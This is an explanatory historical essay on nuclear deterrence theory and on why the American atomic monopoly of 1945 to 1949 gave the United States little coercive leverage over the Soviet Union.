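# Why nuclear weapons equalized power among states instead of concentrating it

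## How a weapon that defeats defense can make states more equal

Nuclear weapons get their explosive energy from splitting heavy atomic nuclei or, in the hydrogen bomb, from fusing light ones as well. The United States tested the first one in July 1945 and destroyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki with two more that August. It was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949. Britain followed in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964, and India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea later built their own. Nobody has used one in war since Nagasaki.

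Nobody has found a reliable way to protect a city from nuclear weapons. The United States had them first but did not come to rule the others, and Britain, France and China later came to rely on small national forces against a far larger Soviet one. An observer in 1945 could reasonably have expected the United States to gain what the philosopher Nick Bostrom has since called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals, because a weapon that no one can stop seems to favor whoever has the most of it, and above all a country that has it alone.

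The usual explanation is the theory of the nuclear revolution. When two states can each absorb an attack and still wreck the other, neither can meaningfully win a war between them, and the size of each arsenal matters little. The idea emerged within months of Hiroshima, and it depends on a few distinctions that people often blur when they talk about "defense".

### Denial, punishment and compellence

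Strategists call a technology offense-dominant when attacking costs much less than defending against the attack. One measure is the cost-exchange ratio, the amount a defender must spend to cancel each dollar the attacker adds. If that amount is fifty cents, a poor country can keep out a rich one, but if it is five dollars, defending itself would bankrupt the poor country and might bankrupt a rich one too.

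London's experience in 1944 helps explain why the atomic bomb pushed this ratio so far toward the attacker. Germany was launching V-1 flying bombs, small pilotless aircraft that each carried a little under a ton of explosive. On 28 August, the defenders' best day, 101 V-1s approached England, 97 were brought down, and four reached London. The city could carry on after four such explosions, but not after four atomic bombs. *Implications for Military Policy* (Brodie, 1946) concludes that a country might shoot down nine of every ten attacking planes and still lose its cities.

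A state that cannot block an attack may still be able to discourage one if it can inflict unacceptable harm in return. This is called deterrence by punishment, as distinct from deterrence by denial, which means discouraging an attack by being able to defeat it. In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), the political scientist Kenneth Waltz used "deterrence" only for punishment, because a state can have either ability without the other. The Maginot Line, France's belt of frontier forts between the world wars, was built to stop an invader but could not hurt Germany. A missile submarine can destroy the attacker's cities but cannot stop an incoming warhead.

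Deterrence uses threats to keep a rival from acting, while compellence uses them to make another state do something or undo something it has done, as when Napoleon III threatened to bombard Tripoli unless the Turks gave Roman Catholics control of the Holy Places in Palestine. The difference affects who gains from nuclear weapons. People readily believe that a country will retaliate if its capital is destroyed, but they find it harder to believe that a country will destroy its neighbor's cities to get a province, at least if the neighbor can destroy some in return. Waltz added that the defender will usually value its own territory more than the attacker values taking a piece of it, and that both know this.

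### Why retaliation changes who benefits

Many of the scientists who built the bomb thought it favored aggressors. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, called it a weapon of aggression, surprise and terror. Brodie replied that this was true only if the attacker need not fear retaliation, an assumption Oppenheimer had left unstated. If the enemy can retaliate, surprise is worth rather little, because the attacker destroys its enemy's cities only hours or days before losing its own. Even if it won, the attacker would suffer more physical destruction than any defeated nation in history. Brodie thought no victory would be worth that, even a guaranteed one.

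Brodie argued that the threat of retaliation did not have to be certain. A good chance of it was enough, or even the belief in a good chance, because "the prediction is more important than the fact." Since both sides would suffer beyond calculation, he expected it to make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than the other. If 2,000 bombs were enough to destroy a rival's economy, it would matter little that one side had 6,000 and the other 2,000. But a country did need a retaliatory force that could survive the attack. He wanted bombs and their carriers scattered over many isolated reservations, underground where possible, with separate communications and a commander free to act if the national leadership was dead.

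Later strategists used the term "first strike" for a nuclear attack meant to destroy the other side's nuclear weapons before it can use them. Counterforce means targeting an opponent's nuclear forces rather than its cities. A state has a secure second strike if it can absorb a first strike and still retaliate with unacceptable damage. When two rivals both have a secure second strike, their situation is called mutual assured destruction, or MAD.

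Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, worked out in the late 1970s how a secure second strike changes the cost-exchange ratio. Protecting cities from nuclear attack is prohibitively expensive, but protecting a retaliatory force is cheap. A state can bury its missiles or send them to sea, and it can offset a rival's spending on ways to destroy them at much lower cost. At that time the United States spent less than one percent of its national product on deterring a direct attack on itself, and most of that bought redundancy. Jervis concluded that a secure second strike protects a state much as a good defense would, even though nobody could defend a city. Two rivals can both have a secure second strike without making each other less safe. Neither gains by shooting first in a crisis, and neither has a purely military reason to match every increase in the other's forces.

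Good defenses had made states more equal before. When fortifications were stronger than artillery, small states could hold off large ones or inflict losses that outweighed the gains of conquest. Nuclear weapons have a similar effect through deterrence. A state whose warheads would survive an attack may not be able to keep an invader out, but it can threaten enough destruction to remove the reasons for invading.

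Waltz extended the argument to small and poor nuclear states by listing what an attacker would have to know to disarm one. The attacker must know that the state has few warheads, exactly how many there are, where they are, and that nobody will move or fire them before the strike arrives. A country with ten real weapons and ten dummies can cheaply deny an attacker that knowledge by letting others infer that it has more. Even a superpower could not be certain of destroying every missile on a nearby island. Waltz noted that in 1962 the American Tactical Air Command promised that a strike would destroy 90 percent of the Soviet missiles in Cuba, but it would not guarantee destroying all of them. A deterrent force must do more than survive an attack, since its owner must also be able to wait out a false alarm without firing and to prevent accidental or unauthorized launches.

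This equality is limited because a small arsenal protects a state from conquest but gives it little power to coerce others. Britain and France gained the ability to punish an attacker, but Waltz pointed out that they remained weak in conventional arms and continued to depend on the United States. Great powers also draw strength from everything else they can afford.

### The same numbers in two kinds of war

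Numbers matter much more in an ordinary battle than in a nuclear war. Suppose two forces of equally good units shoot at each other, and each unit destroys enemies at the same steady rate k. Each side then loses units in proportion to the number of enemies still firing. If S is the size of the stronger side and W the size of the weaker, dS/dt = −kW and dW/dt = −kS. Dividing one equation by the other gives S dS = W dW, so S² − W² stays constant throughout the fight. This is the square law, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published during the First World War.

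If 1,000 units fight 100 to the finish, the difference between the squares of the two sides' numbers stays constant at 1,000,000 − 10,000 = 990,000. When the last of the 100 is gone, the stronger side has √990,000 units left, or about 995. It loses only about five because the smaller force dies too quickly to do much shooting. Real battles seldom go to the finish and rarely let every unit fire at every enemy unit, which reduces the larger side's advantage but does not reverse it.

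Suppose the same numbers are warheads. In a very successful first strike, the stronger side destroys 90 of the weaker side's 100. Of the ten that survive, two malfunction or are intercepted, and eight get through. The stronger side loses up to eight cities, and winning would do little to make up for that.

Increasing the stronger army from 1,000 units to 2,000 against an enemy's 100 cuts its losses in the battle from five to about two and a half, but the same increase in warheads may not reduce a state's losses in a nuclear exchange. The stronger state still loses eight cities unless the extra thousand warheads help it destroy some of the ten enemy warheads that escaped. If those ten escaped because they were at sea in unknown locations, having more warheads will not help the state find them.

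Waltz took the underlying reason from Brodie, who had observed that some weapons "do not have to fight their like". Battleships do, so when Britain launched the *Dreadnought* in 1906, with longer-ranged and heavier guns, every older battleship became obsolete. An old missile only has to survive a new one, which is much simpler than beating it.

The number of arriving warheads is the size of the weaker arsenal, times the fraction that survives, times the fraction of survivors that gets through: 100 × 0.1 × 0.8 = 8. To bring the average down to one, with the same 80 percent getting through, the attacker must destroy 98.75 percent of the arsenal on the ground. Even then, if each of the 100 warheads has an independent one percent chance of arriving, the chance that at least one does is about 63 percent. To be 95 percent confident that none will arrive, the attacker needs a first strike and defenses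 that together miss no more than about one warhead in 2,000. Independence is a simplification, since one blow to the victim's communications might prevent the launch of many warheads and one mistake about their location might spare many. But the attacker cannot test its strike beforehand.

### Five conditions

Each term in that calculation could have been different. The result also depends on the weaker side having an arsenal and the stronger side understanding what it faces, and neither is guaranteed. The bomb makes states more equal only if five conditions hold, and the history of the nuclear age includes cases that test each one.

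1. Defenses cannot stop enough weapons. In the example, interceptors and malfunctions together stopped only two of the ten surviving warheads. Had interceptors caught all ten, the larger power could have attacked at will, and the American attempts at missile defense are the main test.

2. A few arriving weapons suffice. How few is a matter of dispute. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary for most of the 1960s, variously put "unacceptable damage" to the Soviet Union at a fifth to a quarter of its people and half to two-thirds of its industry, a standard that Waltz thought absurdly high. He asked whether Libya would attack Israel's arsenal at the risk of two surviving bombs falling on Tripoli and Benghazi. A writer for the Hoover Institution objects that Brodie's generation generalized from two flimsy and unprepared cities, and that a bomb of Hiroshima's size may do little to a hardened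 target. That is fair as far as it goes, but an owner can harden a missile silo far more easily than a metropolis, so the objection mostly helps the retaliator. The small forces of Britain, France and China put minimal deterrence into practice, the theory that a small force able to retaliate is enough, whatever the size of the opponent's arsenal.

3. Some weapons survive a first strike. If none do, the stronger state has nuclear primacy, the ability to destroy a rival's nuclear forces and escape serious retaliation. American and Soviet efforts to find and hit each other's weapons test this condition, and improvements in accuracy and sensors keep reopening the question.

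4. The opponent knows this. A hidden arsenal that nobody suspects deters nobody. Belief in the owner's will matters too, and here there is an old puzzle, because a country that has already lost its cities gains nothing by retaliating and may bring more warheads on itself. Waltz answered that the attacker would have to be sure of no reply, and could not be. Crises between unequal arsenals show how leaders actually weighed such doubts.

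5. Rivals can acquire the weapons. The whole argument concerns states that have the bomb, and between those that have it and those that don't, the bomb widened the gap. Brodie accepted that a monopolist had no retaliation in kind to fear. He thought the American monopoly bound to be short-lived, and expected that within five to ten years each side in a major war would know how to make bombs. The years from 1945 to 1949 are the test, together with the control of fissile material, the highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium without which no nuclear weapon can be made.

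If the conditions held, Jervis argued in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989), the superpowers would stay at peace, crises would be few, neither side would be eager to press a bargaining advantage to the limit, the status quo would be fairly easy to keep, and political outcomes would not closely follow the nuclear balance. Thirty years later, in a set of reassessments that Francis Gavin introduced in *Book Review Roundtable*, the political scientist Nina Tannenwald found a mixed record. The superpowers never went to war with each other. But leaders who accepted the theory should have been content with small retaliatory forces, and American leaders kept seeking superiority and missile defenses. Jervis attributed this to habit, saying that people thought about nuclear weapons using ideas developed for earlier wars.

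The leaders may also have seen something the theory leaves out. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that a secure second strike is less permanent than the theory assumes, since better accuracy and sensors can make a once-safe arsenal vulnerable. According to Tannenwald in Gavin's roundtable, Brendan Green holds that the Cold War balance was more delicate than the theory implies, which would help explain why the United States competed so hard.

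## What the American atomic monopoly could do, 1945 to 1949

For four years after Hiroshima, no other country could retaliate with atomic weapons against an American atomic attack, so the argument that retaliation makes states more equal did not yet apply. The monopoly's usefulness in a war depended on how many bombs the United States had, how quickly crews could prepare them, and whether bombers could reach Soviet cities and hit them.

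The United States had very few bombs until 1949. The stockpile figures below are from *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, a study of the two countries' rivalry in the monopoly years, and the war plans are from Jacob Battle's *Atomic Cowboys* (2026). A bomb's yield is its explosive force, and a megaton is the force of a million tons of TNT.

| Year | Bombs | Total yield (megatons) | Atomic strikes in the war plans of that year |
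|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | – |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | Pincher: 17 oil-producing cities |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | Broiler: 34 bombs on 24 cities |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | Halfmoon: 70 or more bombs |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | Trojan: 147 bombs on 70 cities |

Before 1949, American war plans relied on more atomic bombs than the United States had. Broiler assumed that at least 100 would be available, but in June 1948 there were about 50.

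American production of atomic bombs nearly collapsed after the war. According to Steven Rearden, in the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *The Formative Years*, many scientists returned to civilian work, uranium ore was scarce, and by the start of 1947 only one of the three plutonium reactors at Hanford, Washington, was in full operation. David Lilienthal, the first chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, later recalled that the agency had inherited only one bomb that would probably have worked. President Truman was shocked to learn this in April 1947. Output recovered during 1948, helped by that spring's tests of three new designs at Eniwetok atoll in the Pacific. The new cores needed less fissile material, and the most powerful design released 49 kilotons, more than twice the force of the Nagasaki bomb.

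### Getting a bomb to its target

Until mid-1948 only 30 to 35 aircraft could carry the bomb, all B-29 propeller bombers from one group at Roswell, New Mexico. A B-29 could not fly from the United States to the Soviet Union and back, so it needed an overseas base. The planners chose Britain and the area around Cairo and Suez, but the Cairo area had just one runway long enough, and they judged Britain's few 6,000-foot runways inadequate. Some targets in the war plan Broiler were so distant that the crews would have had to fly one way.

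The Air Force could not keep finished bombs ready either. The standard weapon was the Fat Man, the type of plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. The historian James Abrahamson describes why nobody could build one far in advance. Its batteries took a day to charge and needed recharging after three days, which meant taking off the bomb's outer casing. The crew had to insert the plutonium core at the last stage because its heat would soften the surrounding explosive within hours. The small device that started the chain reaction also lost half its radioactivity about every four months.

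In 1948 a crew of 39 people needed nearly two days to assemble one atomic bomb, and all the crews together could finish two a day. Preparing the whole stockpile of 50 would have taken 25 days. In a war, the Soviet Union would therefore have faced a couple of atomic attacks a day, with time between them to move people and machinery.

Training gradually eased the problem. In November 1947 an Army unit flew the parts for six bombs to Utah by a roundabout route, to simulate a trip to an overseas base, and finished assembling them there. A B-29 dropped one without its core over a California test range, and its explosives went off at the right height. By January 1949 the unit had seven qualified crews. At the 1948 pace, they could assemble three or four bombs a day, so the 170 bombs of 1949 would still have taken about seven weeks. They may have been faster, since Abrahamson reports that building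 sections beforehand had cut the work on one bomb to hours.

A crew that got a bomb into the air still had to find the target. The United States had no agents inside the Soviet Union before 1949, and much of its information about Soviet industry came from interviews with former soldiers who had fought there. Bomber crews received folders of old and often inaccurate photographs.

In late 1948, General Curtis LeMay took over Strategic Air Command, the force responsible for delivering the bomb. About half of its B-29s were out of service, according to the foreword to Phillip Meilinger's *Bomber* (2012). LeMay ordered a practice attack on Dayton, Ohio, and no crew hit the target. In 303 runs, half the simulated bombs fell more than 10,100 feet (nearly two miles) from the aiming point, too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy the target. The crews were flying over their own country with nobody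 shooting at them.

### Civilian custody

The armed forces did not hold the weapons they planned to use. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the bombs to the Atomic Energy Commission, a civilian agency, and only the president could order their transfer. In December 1947, military representatives argued that the bombs had to be available for instant use and that an attack would require a complicated handover between two organizations. The commission replied that the services lacked the technical skill to look after the weapons, but the services could hardly acquire that skill without having them.

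Truman decided in July 1948, a month into the Soviet blockade of Berlin, that the Atomic Energy Commission would keep custody of the atomic bombs instead of the military. His budget director, James Webb, had pointed out that the Air Force and Navy were still quarreling over which of them would carry out an atomic attack.

Commission custody probably reduced readiness less than the officers feared. The two organizations successfully rehearsed an emergency transfer with dummy weapons that December. Even a clumsy transfer would have added little to the weeks crews needed to assemble the weapons. But dividing responsibility did some harm. The November 1947 exercise had shown that many bomb parts in the commission's storage needed repair before use.

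Secrecy did more damage, because the officers who wrote the war plans had little idea until the end of 1947 how many bombs there were or what they could do. Senator Brien McMahon, the main author of the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, also complained in a 1949 speech that he did not know whether the country had "five bombs, or fifty bombs, or five hundred bombs." The speech appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010).

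### What the bombing would have achieved

James Forrestal, the first secretary of defense, doubted that unescorted bombers could get past a strong fighter defense and did not believe an atomic offensive would break an enemy's will within a week. In October 1948 he asked the Joint Chiefs of Staff how likely the bombers were to reach their targets and what the bombing would do to the Soviet war effort. The chiefs gave the first question to the Air Force, which was confident of success, and the second to a committee of six under Lieutenant General Hubert Harmon, also an Air Force officer.

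In May 1949, the Harmon committee reported on the likely effects of an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities, assuming that every bomb would arrive and leaving out the conventional bombing that would follow. It estimated that the attack would cause up to 6.7 million Soviet casualties, shut down the oil industry, and temporarily cut industrial capacity by 30 to 40 percent. But the committee did not expect the Soviet Union to surrender or its government to fall, and it thought Soviet armies could still invade Western Europe, the Middle East and Asia. It expected most Soviet citizens to see the bombing as proof of what their government had told them about foreign powers, and to resist harder.

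The casualties came to about 4 percent of the population, far below the standard McNamara later set for deterring the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union had also just lost roughly 27 million people in defeating Germany.

The Air Force protested that the committee had ignored fire, and that an average for all industry hid much heavier damage to the targeted plants. Both objections to the damage estimate were reasonable, but they did less to weaken the prediction about the invasion, because an army that already has its tanks and ammunition can advance for some time after the factories supplying it have stopped.

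The committee also made the bombing look more effective than it would have been by assuming perfect delivery. Early in 1950 the Pentagon's new Weapons Systems Evaluation Group concluded that the Air Force could carry out the planned offensive only in theory. It lacked secure bases and overseas fuel, and the group expected it to lose 30 to 50 percent of its bombers. If all those bombers had been lost on the way in, only 25 to 35 bombs from a stockpile of 50 would have been dropped, and some of those might have missed. The number dropped would have been higher in practice, because some bombers would have been lost on the way home.

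The Harmon committee called atomic bombing the only way to do serious damage quickly, and it recommended building up the means to deliver as many bombs as possible. General Omar Bradley, the Army's chief of staff, found the report "maddeningly ambiguous," but its two findings are compatible. The bomb was the best weapon the United States had for a war with the Soviet Union, but it could not win that war alone.

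### Losing Europe first

By 1948 the United States had the equivalent of two combat divisions in Germany, busy with occupation duty. The British estimated in March 1949 that all the Western forces there could field about ten divisions. The Soviet Union had 175, including 30 to 35 in Eastern Europe outside its own borders, and the Americans believed it could expand to 320 within 30 days of mobilizing.

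Counting divisions exaggerates the gap, since many Soviet divisions were below strength and American intelligence rated a Soviet division at half to two-thirds the fighting power of an American one. Even so, the 30 to 35 divisions already in Eastern Europe had the fighting power of roughly 15 to 23 American ones, and most of the Red Army was behind them. The United States had nearly three times the Soviet Union's economic output, but it would have needed many months to turn that into divisions. In November 1948 Truman approved a policy paper that estimated Soviet forces could overrun continental Europe and the Near East as far as Cairo in about six months. Other estimates were that Europe would fall in two months.

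American plans therefore began with the Western armies retreating to Britain and the Cairo-Suez area while bombers attacked Soviet industry. Offtackle, which the Joint Chiefs approved in December 1949, assigned 220 atomic bombs to 104 cities and still assumed that the allies would lose Western Europe. David Holloway, in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962*, describes the rest of the plan as a repetition of the Second World War, in which the allies would hold Britain and North Africa, bomb, build up their forces, and land in Europe again. He finds from fragmentary evidence that Soviet planners in 1950 imagined much the same war.

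The atomic offensive also depended on conventional forces, whose weakness it was supposed to offset. Forrestal noted in his diary that bombers had to operate within 1,500 miles of their targets, so the Army had to hold the airfields and the Navy had to keep the sea lanes open. Yet the Americans thought Soviet forces could reach Cairo and bombard Britain heavily from the air.

Truman was reluctant to use the bomb again, but even a president eager to use it would have had to consider how the Red Army could respond. The Soviet Union could not yet strike American cities, but it could retaliate without nuclear weapons by seizing Western Europe, the region the United States most wanted to protect.

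### Before hydrogen bombs and missiles

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, when the American stockpile had only just begun to grow quickly. Brodie's point that a defender could shoot down nine of every ten bombers and still lose its cities depended on the attacker having plenty of bombs. With a stockpile of 50, the same losses would have let five bombs through. That would have been a catastrophe for five cities, but the Soviet Union could have gone on fighting. Soviet defenses were also improving. The new MiG-15 jet fighter could easily catch a B-29, and as late as 1950 the Americans had no fighter with the range to escort bombers to their targets.

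In the 1950s engineers removed these limits. Factories mass-produced bombs that crews could store for long periods and arm in flight. Aerial refueling freed bombers from vulnerable overseas bases, and jet bombers replaced propeller-driven ones.

The hydrogen bomb made accuracy much less important. The United States tested a 10-megaton device in November 1952 and a 15-megaton one in 1954. The second had more than three times the yield of the whole 1949 stockpile and over 1,000 times that of the Hiroshima bomb. The distance at which blast does a given amount of damage grows with the cube root of the yield, so a bomb 1,000 times as powerful reaches 10 times as far and covers 100 times the area. A two-mile miss would have spared the target in LeMay's practice attack, but it hardly matters when a weapon wrecks buildings ten miles away. Winston Churchill wrote to President Eisenhower in March 1954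 that, from what he had heard, four or five such bombs would obliterate several million people in London.

Long-range ballistic missiles, which followed at the end of the 1950s, were far harder to intercept than bombers. A propeller bomber spent hours in the air, often within reach of fighters and guns. A missile could cross between continents in about half an hour, and neither fighters nor guns could reach its warhead as it fell from space at several miles a second.

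By then the attacker's advantage was close to what Brodie had described, but the United States was no longer the only country with nuclear weapons. It tested its first hydrogen device three years after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb in 1953 and a full one in 1955, before either country had an intercontinental missile in service.

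## Why the monopoly was not used to impose outcomes

In the late 1940s the United States had the world's only nuclear arsenal. It could not have won a war against the Soviet Union by itself, but some American officials expected it to help in negotiations. James Byrnes, who became Truman's secretary of state in July 1945, thought the bomb would make the Soviet Union easier to deal with. Over the next four years the two countries quarreled over peace treaties, the control of atomic energy, Iran, Turkey, Eastern Europe and Germany. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union and seldom threatened to, and it got its way in only some of these disputes.

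### The London meeting

The foreign ministers of the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met in London from 11 September to 2 October 1945 to prepare peace treaties with Germany's wartime allies. The Red Army had occupied Romania and Bulgaria, and both had pro-Soviet governments. Byrnes and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, refused to discuss treaties with either country until it had a more broadly democratic government.

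Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, wrote in his diary that Byrnes was going to London with "the implied threat of the bomb in his pocket," according to the Department of Energy history *Search for a Policy on International Control, 1945*. Byrnes never made the threat formally, but both sides joked about it. At one tense moment Vyacheslav Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, asked Byrnes whether he had an atomic bomb in his side pocket. According to the reference work *American Foreign Relations*, Byrnes told Molotov at a reception that he would pull an atomic bomb out of his hip pocket "and let you have it" if Molotov did not stop stalling.

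Molotov reported to Stalin by cable every day and received instructions in return. The Russian historian Pechatnov (1999) published many of these cables in *The Allies are Pressing on you to Break your Will…*, and they show how little Stalin feared a breakdown. On 12 September he told Molotov to concede nothing on Romania. The next day he told him not to fear a meeting that decided nothing, because if the Allies signed a treaty with Italy alone, the Soviet Union would have a precedent for making its own treaties with Romania and Bulgaria.

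In *Molotov telegram to Stalin* (28 September 1945), Molotov agreed that failure was better than significant concessions. He told Stalin that Byrnes wanted to go home with a success, which gave them a way to put pressure on the Americans. Byrnes had the bomb, but he was the one who needed an agreement. The Red Army was already in Romania and Bulgaria, so Stalin would lose nothing there if the talks collapsed.

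The Soviet Union gained nothing new either. Stalin wanted to administer Tripolitania, part of the Italian colony of Libya, and he reminded the Americans that, when they still wanted his help against Japan, they had agreed in principle to support such a claim. He offered to do without a naval base there, but the British and Americans still refused.

Byrnes returned from London disillusioned with the bomb as a diplomatic weapon. In Moscow in December 1945, he settled for a promise that two opposition politicians would join each of the Romanian and Bulgarian governments. The United States recognized the Romanian government a few weeks later.

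### The Baruch Plan

Before he retired in September 1945, Stimson proposed that the United States go directly to the Soviet Union and offer to stop making atomic bombs if the Soviets did the same. He warned Truman that negotiating with the weapon "rather ostentatiously on our hip" would increase Soviet distrust. The cabinet discussed the idea on 21 September without enthusiasm. In polls that month, about 70 percent of the public and over 90 percent of the congressmen questioned opposed sharing atomic secrets.

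Truman decided to work through the United Nations instead. According to the State Department's *United States Delegation Minutes of an Informal Meeting* (1945), Byrnes accepted a Soviet request at the December meeting in Moscow that the new UN Atomic Energy Commission report to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

In June 1946 the American delegate to the commission, the financier Bernard Baruch, proposed an international authority that would control dangerous atomic work, inspect every country and punish violators. No country could veto the punishment. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a treaty that would require every signatory to destroy its atomic weapons within three months but made no provision for inspection.

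Each proposal asked the other side to give up its protection first. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have had to admit inspectors and end its bomb program while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's, the United States would have destroyed its bombs without any way to check whether the Soviet Union was building some. Truman refused to "throw away our gun" until he was certain that no other country could build bombs to use against the United States. The commission approved Baruch's plan at the end of the year by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it could not take effect without Soviet consent.

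The United States made no threat to get the plan adopted. The only pressure on the Soviet Union was the prospect of facing a growing American arsenal, and Stalin had already chosen to counter it by building a Soviet bomb. Holloway notes that on 20 August 1945, two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin signed the decree that turned the Soviet atomic project into a crash program.

The United States had more success with its ally Britain. Under wartime agreements, Britain had a right to half the uranium ore of the Belgian Congo and a veto over American use of the bomb. In December 1947 the British gave up the veto and let the United States have more of the ore in return for a promise of technical help with peaceful atomic energy.

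### Iran and Turkey

Soviet troops had occupied northern Iran during the war and were due to leave by 2 March 1946, but they stayed. Truman wanted them out, and Iran took the matter to the United Nations with American support. The last Soviet troops left in May. Truman later said that he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have never found one. Stalin had also secured the promise of an oil agreement, which makes it harder to credit American pressure alone. But when Iran broke that promise, he did not send the troops back.

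The Soviet Union had also been pressing Turkey for shared control of the straits between the Black Sea and the Mediterranean. On 7 August 1946 it formally asked to revise the treaty that governed them, and it moved modest forces in the region. The United States encouraged Turkey to refuse and sent warships to the eastern Mediterranean. Turkey refused, and after a brief exchange of notes the Soviets let the matter drop.

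The United States got what it wanted in the disputes over Iran and Turkey without an open nuclear threat. Its task was fairly easy, because both governments were already resisting the Soviet Union and needed only support. In Turkey, the Soviet Union would have had to start a war to get any further.

### Eastern Europe

In Eastern Europe, the United States wanted the free elections that Stalin had promised at the Yalta conference in February 1945, above all in Poland, and governments that included more than Communists and their partners. It protested and withheld recognition but did not threaten war. Communists gradually took control of Poland, Hungary, Romania and Bulgaria, and in February 1948 they took power in Czechoslovakia.

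The line between the two camps ran close to where the armies had stopped in 1945. American and Soviet requests across that line both failed. On 16 August 1945, a week after Nagasaki, Stalin asked Truman for an occupation zone in Japan. Truman refused, and on 27 August the Soviet military forbade its ships and planes to go near Hokkaido, Japan's northernmost main island. Stalin also told the French and Italian Communists to cooperate with coalition governments until the fall of 1947, and he gave the Greek Communists only limited help.

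### The Berlin blockade

In 1948 the Soviet Union was the country trying to force a change. On 1 June the United States, Britain and France agreed to create a West German state, and on 18 June they announced a new currency for their occupation zones. Stalin feared that Germany would recover as part of a bloc directed against him. By 24 June Soviet forces had cut every road, rail and water route to the western sectors of Berlin, which lay deep inside the Soviet zone. Stalin made clear that he would not reopen the routes in exchange for talks about the currency alone. He wanted the Western powers to postpone the West German government. If they refused, the blockade might drive them out of the city.

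Truman wanted to stay in Berlin and go ahead with the West German state. The American and British air forces began flying supplies into the city, although officials on both sides doubted that an airlift could sustain it. On 15 July the United States announced that it would send 60 B-29 bombers to Britain, and they arrived by the end of the month.

The B-29 was the type of plane that had bombed Hiroshima, but the ones sent to Britain were not equipped for atomic bombs, and no bombs went with them. *American Foreign Relations* says they may have been modified to carry the weapon. Holloway says they were not, as does the historian Dingman in *Atomic Diplomacy during the Korean War* (1988). The numbers support them, since until that summer the whole Air Force had 30 to 35 atomic-capable bombers, about half as many planes as it sent to Britain.

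In *The Soviet Union versus the United States*, the political scientist Paul Avey argues that the Soviets probably knew the gesture was empty, and that it would have made little difference if they had not. They already expected the United States to use atomic bombs in any war. On 30 June, two weeks before the announcement, the Soviet leadership had approved new antiaircraft forces, with Moscow as the priority.

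The blockade was also much looser than it could have been. Soviet officers kept working with Western officials at the Berlin Air Safety Center, which managed the airlift's air routes. They did not jam the radars, and they allowed trade between the Soviet zone and the western sectors. In October 1948 American intelligence reported that this trade still met most of the western sectors' needs. If Stalin had stopped the trade and interfered with the planes, the airlift would probably have failed, but the United States might have tried to reach the city by force.

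Stalin ended the blockade in May 1949 in return for another foreign ministers' meeting. At that meeting, the Soviets accepted an obligation to keep the land and water routes open, a clearer commitment than the Western powers had before the crisis. The plans for a West German state went ahead.

Dingman found that in the summer of 1948 American officials doubted the bombers had directly helped settle the crisis. As they forgot the details, they came to believe the bombers had worked. In July 1950, two weeks into the Korean War, they sent B-29s to Britain again.

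### What held American leaders back

The small stockpile is the simplest explanation for American restraint, but it explains the planners' pessimism about a war better than it explains the diplomacy, because few officials knew how many bombs there were. Byrnes went to London when the United States had about two bombs, and he still hoped they would be useful. American leaders also did not become more demanding as the stockpile grew. By June 1950 the United States had nearly 300 bombs and more than 260 aircraft to carry them. Even then, the Strategic Air Command estimated that it would need three months to bomb Moscow into submission.

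The Red Army's ability to seize Western Europe gave American leaders a stronger reason for caution. The policy paper Truman approved in November 1948 warned that Soviet control of Europe and the Near East would be an unacceptable danger to the United States. Secretary of State George Marshall thought Soviet domination of all Germany would be the greatest threat. This reason matters most for Berlin, where the Western armies were hopelessly outnumbered. It matters less for the London meeting, when large American and British armies were still in Europe, though everyone could see they were going home. That autumn Time's *The Nations Words Pistols* described the armies and the secret of the bomb as "melting assets" for the United States and Britain.

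Truman did not want to use the bomb again. *The Most Awful Responsibility* (Wellerstein 2025) describes his meeting with military leaders and the Atomic Energy Commission on 21 July 1948, six days after the announcement about the B-29s. Defense Secretary Forrestal, backed by the Joint Chiefs and all three service secretaries, wanted the armed forces to have custody of the bombs. Truman replied that the bomb was a terrible thing to order used. "You have got to understand that this isn't a military weapon," he said. Because it killed women, children and unarmed people, he argued, the country had to treat it differently from rifles and cannon. Army Secretary Kenneth Royall objected that spending 98 percent of the atomic budget on weapons made no sense if they were never going to use them. Two days later Truman told his cabinet that the bombs would stay in civilian hands.

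This account comes from the diary of David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman, who had just won the argument and had reason to remember the president as agreeing with him. But Truman had also told the commissioners twice in the spring that he never wanted to use the bomb again, which fits Truman's behavior throughout the period.

Truman did not rule out using the bomb, however. In May 1948 Royall had asked for a decision on whether the United States intended to use atomic weapons in a war, and who would order it. The National Security Council responded with a paper, NSC-30, that told the military to plan for using them and left the decision to the president. The paper did not say when he should use them, and it warned that the Soviets might be tempted to attack if they had "the slightest reason" to think the United States might hold back. Truman gave it his tacit approval in September.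 A few days later he told military leaders that he prayed he would never have to make the decision, but that nobody should doubt he would make it if necessary.

Truman's reluctance to use the bomb helps explain why he did not bargain with it, but it does not explain Stalin's firmness, because the Soviets had little reason to count on it. They read American war talk in the press and had spies reporting on American plans. On 9 June 1948, shortly before the Berlin blockade, the Soviet embassy formally protested a *Newsweek* article in which the head of the Strategic Air Command discussed bombing Moscow, Leningrad and Kiev.

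### Why Stalin did not give way

Stalin took the bomb seriously. He privately called it a "powerful thing," and he told his scientists that Hiroshima had destroyed the balance of power. Gromyko remembered that the General Staff worried about what the United States could do to the main Soviet cities with only 10 or 15 bombs. In 1950 Stalin said that a few bombs could destroy Moscow.

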